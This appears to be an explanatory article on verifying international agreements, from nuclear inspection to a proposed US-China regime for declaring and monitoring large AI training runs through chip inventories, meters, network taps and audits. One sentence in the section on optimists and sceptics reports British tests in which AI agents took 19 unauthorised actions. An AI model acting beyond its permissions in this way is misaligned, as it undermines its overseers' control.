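Biology is the least favourable case for inspection. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and a few cells can grow into a large stock, so inspectors cannot account for quantities of material as they do with uranium. The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing verification system. Members spent years negotiating a protocol to create one, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The War on the Rocks article attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. Those disputes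 were harder to settle because inspectors looking for a weapon would have had to examine valuable industrial processes.

An international agency could in principle reduce the security risk of inspection by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the agency to report cheating and to keep out the other side's spies. The CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might doubt that the agency could keep spies out. In the test-ban talks, Khrushchev objected even to a single administrator for the detection network. According to the State Department summary, he complained that Western proposals would subject Soviet defence to "the will of a third party".

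### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

To avoid relying on the inspector's discretion, physicists have applied the idea of a zero-knowledge proof to physical objects, so that the equipment never records the secret. This could help inspectors verify a treaty on dismantling warheads.

*ZKPs* (2020) describes a method from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory that compares two objects. One could be a warhead that the inspectors already trust, and the other a warhead due for dismantling. With some invented numbers, it works roughly as follows:

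1. The host secretly exposes two films to the inverse of the warhead's radiation image and seals them in boxes. Where a genuine warhead would add 30 units of exposure, the host has already put 70.
2. The inspector chooses which film to place behind which object.
3. The host irradiates both objects. A genuine warhead brings every point on its film to 100, so the inspector sees only an even grey.
4. If a fake adds 45 units at that point instead of 30, the total is 115 and a mark appears.

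A dishonest host could prepare one film to suit the real warhead and another to suit the fake, but the inspector would put them behind the wrong objects half the time. If the host prepared new films for each of ten rounds, the probability of a fake passing all ten rounds would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000.

Another approach uses neutrons, which nuclear materials absorb in distinctive patterns. The host places the warhead's core and a filter of secret thickness in the neutron beam, and the inspector measures only their combined effect. If the core contributes 3 and the filter 5, the inspector measures 8, which could equally come from 2 and 6. A fake core that contributed 4 would raise the total to 9.

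*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulated a neutron method that hides the sensitive information before the detector records anything. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports a physical experiment designed to show that such a method could catch fakes. The experiment is better evidence that the method detects fakes than that it keeps the design secret, because the researchers did not make the additional measurements needed to test secrecy.

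These methods support the idea that an inspector can confirm a narrow fact without learning everything behind it. But they only compare objects, and two identical fakes would match, so inspectors need at least one warhead they have good reason to believe is real, perhaps one taken from a missile on active duty. Inspectors can also test only the warheads the host brings out. To find hidden ones, they would still have to search military sites, where inspection poses the greatest security risk.

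## A proposed US–China agreement to declare large training runs

A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and uses a great deal of electricity, so a state should find it harder to hide than a warhead. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, relies on this in *Proving the Negative* (2026), which describes an agreement between the United States and China as a test case. Each state would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them.

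The US and China have not agreed to declare large training runs, or to anything similar. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither includes any means of verification or enforcement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the two presidents agreed in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor that promise, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

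### What each side would declare

Daley's agreement covers any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on specified types of chip. A state could train at any scale if it declared the run first and allowed monitoring. The aim is to give each side warning of what the other is building. Daley accepts that this is weaker than a limit on capabilities, but thinks it could still make surprises less harmful.

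National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow set of records or reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker of RAND and colleagues, separates declarations about which clusters an organisation owns from declarations about what it does with them. Declarations about use would include model weights, data and code, so they would have to pass through technology that kept these secret from the other state.

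Declarations alone would repeat the weakness of the Hiroshima reports. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Daley would let the secretariat request managed access to a site when evidence suggested a breach. The checks described below could produce at least four kinds of evidence:

- chips missing from an inventory;
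- chip time or electricity use that the declared work does not explain;
- a record of training that the secretariat cannot reproduce;
- a credible report from an employee or an intelligence agency.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the checker could ask for clarification before investigating, then demand more intrusive monitoring, and eventually seek a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance which breaches count as significant and what the consequences should be, such as tighter inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets.

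### The size of a reportable run

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure that California uses to define a frontier model. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and spends 40% of that capacity on useful work, completes the following amount in 90 days:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A run at the threshold would therefore need

10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

for the full 90 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. If each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the cluster would need about 48 megawatts.

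A state with more chips could finish much sooner. Baker and colleagues noted that frontier development was already approaching the use of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. With 300,000 of the chips in this example, the same run would take less than ten days. A secretariat that received records every three months might learn of the run only after the developer had trained and copied the model. Daley says that learning of it so late would provide information but no warning. The agreement therefore needs monitoring during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity.

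### Checking chip time and electricity

The secretariat can test a declaration by comparing the chip time available at a site with the chip time the declared work should have taken. Suppose a site has 50,000 of these chips and its operator declares a training run half the size of the threshold, along with some work for customers.

| Over 90 days | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available from 50,000 chips | 108 |
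| Declared training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 35 |
| Declared work for customers | 30 |
| Declared idle time | 43 |

Each figure needs a different check. Inspectors can count the chips, and cameras can help confirm that nobody adds or removes any later. The chips' own records support the figures for training and customer work once someone has checked a sample of them. Power meters can check the declared idle time, because a busy chip draws much more electricity than an idle one. If the meters show that the chips were busy throughout, 43 million chip-hours of work are unexplained, enough for another 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding that to the declared training could bring the total above the threshold.

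The 40% figure is the weak point in this calculation, because Baker and colleagues report that the share of a chip's capacity doing useful work can range from below 1% to around 90%. If the operator in the example secretly reached 50%, its declared run would take only 28 million chip-hours, leaving seven million for undeclared work. The secretariat could guard against this by assuming that every operator was highly efficient, but an honest operator with badly tuned software would then struggle to explain its chip time and would look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators become more efficient, perhaps with compensation for the technology transferred.

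Electricity use provides a second estimate of computation, although the conversion is also difficult. The energy needed for each operation depends on the type of arithmetic, how often the chip fetches data from memory, and the chip's temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, even the time of day changed the cluster's speed by 1–2%. A more promising check compares how power use rises and falls with the pattern that the declared program produces on similar, trusted hardware. To evade all these checks, an operator would need to falsify its chip count, records and meter readings consistently.

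### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues break the problem into four tasks. A checker must establish that the declared work was real, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large clusters are hidden elsewhere. They propose six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four.

1. **Security features inside AI chips.** The chip accepts only approved system software and signs records of the programs it runs. This gives the clearest view of the chip's activity, and some chips already have versions of the necessary features. But researchers with small budgets have broken similar features before, and the state under inspection may have designed or made the chips. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
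2. **Network taps.** Devices attached to the connections between chips or servers record a sample of the data that passes through. Operators could add some versions to existing equipment. At 100 gigabytes a second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it has to sample or process the data immediately. Nobody has yet solved the problem of establishing from these samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.
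3. **Analog sensors.** Power meters and other instruments measure the chips from outside, while trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work. The sensors can be fairly simple, but the best coverage might require millions of them, and small violations could still hide within the margin of error.
4. **Whistleblower programmes.** Employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and can report false ones. Regular meetings with the checker make it harder for a government to silence them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a large project usually has many potential witnesses.
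5. **Interviews.** Checkers question employees about a narrow set of agreed subjects and look for inconsistencies. Unlike a whistleblower, an interviewee may reveal a violation without meaning to. The method depends on how well the people involved can lie.
6. **National intelligence.** Each state uses informants, intercepted communications and cyber operations to look for violations. It can do this without the other's consent, but may be unable to show its evidence to anyone else without exposing its sources.

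Governments could introduce the last three layers fairly soon, because they have used similar methods in other fields. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress and independent teams try to break the equipment. The reliability of the human layers is also uncertain, and may fall if AI reduces the number of people needed to develop a model.

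Overlapping layers can make up for some of these weaknesses. If a secret run has a 50% chance of escaping each of three layers, and the layers fail independently, its chance of escaping all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. But a state could weaken all the human layers together by entrusting the run to a small team under close surveillance. The technical layers would still help, since even a small team needs chips and electricity. And a state that tampers with chips or meters has to involve engineers, who might talk.

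The layers also need to cover all four tasks. If the checks had a 95% chance of finding an undeclared run at a known site but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, a cheat would build a hidden site. Adding another meter to the known site would not improve the chance of finding the hidden one.

### Re-checking records at random

A secretariat could not repeat every declared calculation, because it would need as much computing as the two countries together. It can instead choose records at random and re-run the work they describe. If a share f of the records is false and the secretariat checks n of them, the calculation used earlier for sampling gives its chance of catching at least one:

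1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% are false and it checks 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

This figure assumes that the operator commits to its records before it learns which ones the secretariat will check, and that the secretariat chooses those records at random from a much larger set and recognises every false one it examines. If the secretariat recognised only 70% of the false records it examined, its chance of detecting the cheating would fall to about 88%. An operator that falsified only 0.1% of its records would escape detection about three times in four, and the secretariat would need about 3,000 checks to restore the 95% chance.

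However, a run above the threshold is hard to hide in such a small share of the records. Suppose a country's declared data centres contain a million of the chips described earlier and produce one record for every chip-hour. Hiding 69 million chip-hours over 90 days would mean falsifying about 3.2% of the records, and 100 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one falsified record.

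Honest records can also fail a re-check because of rounding differences. If a re-check wrongly rejected 0.5% of honest records, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm about 78% of the time. The secretariat would have to repeat a failed check, and probably look for a pattern of failures, before accusing anyone.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one process in which network taps capture the evidence and the system commits to it before anyone evaluates it. Computers without an outside connection then examine a random sample. The commitment prevents the operator from changing a record after it is selected, but the sample can include only data that passed through the taps. Random checks inside declared data centres reveal nothing about undeclared clusters.

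### A data centre that both sides trust

To re-run a rival's work, the secretariat needs a computer that can read the rival's code and data without revealing them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford and other institutions, propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and secure together. A check would work roughly as follows:

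1. As the developer trains its model, equipment in its data centre produces cryptographic commitments to the code, data and model.
2. The developer later sends the actual files, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. The neutral computers confirm that the files match the commitments.
4. They run the other state's tests, which can also remain secret.
5. Only the results leave the building.

The commitments in the first step could come from enclave features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new networking equipment that commits to all the traffic entering and leaving the chips. The enclave features could be used sooner but rely on the chips' security. The networking equipment avoids that reliance but needs more research. Using both would give each state some protection if the other had found a way to defeat one.

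Harack and colleagues think rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Equipment outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design and deploy, while new features inside the chips would take years to spread. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including rapid improvement in algorithms, efficient training across many sites, and secret military uses that a treaty might have to cover, so their forecast should still hold if conditions are easier. They are less cautious about politics, because they count the five years only from when governments commit money and allow access to their data centres.

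Miles Brundage helped write both this report and the paper on the six layers, so their similar conclusions are not fully independent. Even a successful system might fall short of AAL-4, the highest of the assurance levels discussed earlier.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent paper by Chinese and Western researchers, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. It discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In Daley's agreement, interviews and managed access would presumably count as oversight, cryptographic evidence about a training run as proof, and meters and taps as infrastructure. Each covers something the others miss. For example, a proof might confirm the computation used in a declared run, while a meter could show that the same building was doing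 other work and an interview might reveal a second building.

Shih and colleagues stress that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that both countries need to trust the research behind them. If only American engineers designed the meters, Chinese officials would have good reason to worry about hidden transmitters. Chinese engineers could inspect a shared design and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. The paper binds neither government, but it gives researchers in both countries a common set of terms before any negotiation begins.

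### Chips and runs outside the count

The most direct way to evade the agreement would be to use chips the secretariat does not know about. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023. If all of them matched the chips in the earlier example, the 32,000 needed for a complete run would be 0.8% of the total. An inventory that was 99% accurate could miss that many chips.

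*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips. But chips that buyers already own would be difficult to trace. An inventory based on Nvidia's sales would also miss chips made in China. According to Bessent, China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it tries to build its own supply. The secretariat would therefore need access to Chinese factories as well as to foreign suppliers' records.

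*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Some, such as satellite surveillance, need little or none, while others depend on access to sites or on rules about hardware. A state could use the first group to look for suspicious buildings even if the other state refused an inspection. However, a satellite image of a data centre reveals little about what its chips are calculating, and a state could put chips in buildings that don't look like data centres.

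A second problem is that a developer could divide a run among sites, companies or countries. Ten sites with 3,200 chips each would together have enough capacity for the run in the example, though none would look very large on its own. Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement might have to monitor quite small data centres. They also suggest limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other, but the group's outside connection would be fast enough only to deliver text to customers, not to train a large model with other groups. The agreement would also need to define when several related jobs count as one run. Otherwise, a developer could stop below the threshold, rename the model and continue training.

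Daley treats the agreement as bilateral to keep the example simple, but acknowledges that a real one would also need cooperation from the states that host the relevant chips and cloud services. Otherwise, a Chinese or American company could rent computing capacity abroad.

Better algorithms create a different problem because they can let a developer build the kind of model the threshold was meant to reveal without having to declare the training run. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two years, or about 8,000 chips for 90 days. The parties could lower the threshold to match, but the secretariat would then have to monitor more sites and detect smaller discrepancies. Developers can also improve a model's answers without a new training run by letting it compute for longer when it is used.

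Baker and colleagues do not expect a computation threshold to work indefinitely. They think verification could help states understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Daley likewise considers a large training run a useful warning sign, and thinks the parties would have to revise what they monitor as the technology changes.

### What compliance data reveals

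Monitoring this agreement also involves the trade-off between transparency and security that obstructed the 1963 test ban. The same cluster may do commercial, intelligence and military work. An inspector confirming the size of a training run could learn how quickly a state can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a company organises its most valuable research.

A stream of harmless-looking reports could reveal secrets. Daley explains that repeated reports may expose the timing of a laboratory's experiments, while chip outages may indicate how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and can store them to examine again with better AI in a few years. So a state deciding what to disclose must guess what future AI could work out from it.

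Lists of data-centre locations could also help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear bases despite a similar risk. That precedent is encouraging, but records of chip use might reveal the work done inside data centres, which sharing locations did not do for the nuclear bases.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. For example, sealed equipment could read a site's power meters every second but report to the secretariat only whether the total matched the declared work. Researchers would test beforehand how much someone could learn by combining many such reports. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited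 verification tasks but did not test a complete system against a hostile state.

The frequency of reports also affects how much they reveal. A yes-or-no answer every hour could show when a training run started, crashed and resumed. One answer every three months would reveal much less, but a cluster of 300,000 chips could complete a run at the threshold in under ten days, so a run could finish before the next report. If the secretariat needed at least a few days to respond, it would want an answer every few days. The inspected state would have to accept whatever its rival could infer from those answers.

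Daley warns that concerns about spying and doubts about compliance can reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts its data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite this uncertainty to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear. To make this less likely, Daley recommends that a jointly trusted panel test possible ways of cheating under conditions agreed in advance, then publish its conclusions and margins of error but not the methods. Negotiators would still have to decide how much risk to accept, but they would have a common estimate of its size.

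### Optimists and sceptics

Nuclear history gives the optimists some support. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of checking large-scale AI development would be no greater than those nuclear inspectors have managed before. It recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly if governments later want to. Scher and Thiergart add that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that is not ready. A state that wanted an agreement next year could station inspectors in data centres while engineers worked on better meters.

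Some optimists also hope that cryptography can reduce the need for intrusive access. An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could use it to check each other's compliance with a treaty without revealing their secrets. In China, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) calls more generally for proof of AI safety, citing British tests in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions. The case for cryptography is strongest for narrow claims about declared work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of a claim that training follows agreed code and data, but notes that some schemes also need network taps or power monitors. Amodo develops verification tools, so it has an interest in governments wanting them.

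Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, take the opposite view. They emphasise how much AI could increase a state's power and how heavily the United States and China are investing in it. Another paper from the same institute, the National Institute for Public Policy, objects that arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability. It argues that the real competition is over chips, factories, talent and energy.

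This objection is strong against a treaty that tries to count AI weapons. Harack and colleagues also expect five years of work to allow only limited verification of such weapons. The objection is weaker against Daley's agreement, which counts the use of chips, one of the inputs on the institute's list. But the sceptics' concern about power still applies. Daley accepts that if a temporary lead in AI could become permanent, the leading state would have little reason to warn its rival of the training run that might secure that lead.

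A duty to declare runs should at least be easier to enforce than a ban on them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and dangerous research. A party that cheated on that agreement could gain a model that nobody else was allowed to build. Daley's agreement would let it build the same model openly, so cheating would gain it only secrecy. Suppose that the loss from being caught is 6, secrecy is worth 1 and a forbidden model is worth 12. By the deterrence formula used earlier for nuclear tests, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is then 1/7 (14%) for the declaration agreement and 12/18 (67%) for the ban. These numbers are invented, and secrecy would be worth much more if surprise gave a lasting advantage.

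Current politics are unfavourable to an agreement. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models' output, which Beijing denied. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In November, Washington tightened its restrictions on the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent. These controls might make chips easier to track by concentrating them in fewer countries, but they also give China reason to suspect that monitoring is another way to hold it back. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could relax some bans in exchange for being able to verify how buyers use the chips.

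Neither government collects everything it would need to declare. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing body has an annual budget of only $15 million. In China, several agencies jointly supervise AI. According to a China technology analyst in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, they can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public services, but the rules do not give outside evaluators continuing access during training. Both countries would probably need new domestic rules before a joint secretariat had anything reliable to check.

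Preparation could start without a treaty. IFP, a US think tank, recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Daley cites the precedent of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before a comprehensive test-ban treaty adopted many of its ideas. AI is changing too fast for another project of that length, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises. For instance, engineers from each country could try to hide an undeclared job on a small cluster while the other side looked for it. The results would give negotiators measured detection rates, which their predecessors in 1963 largely lacked.
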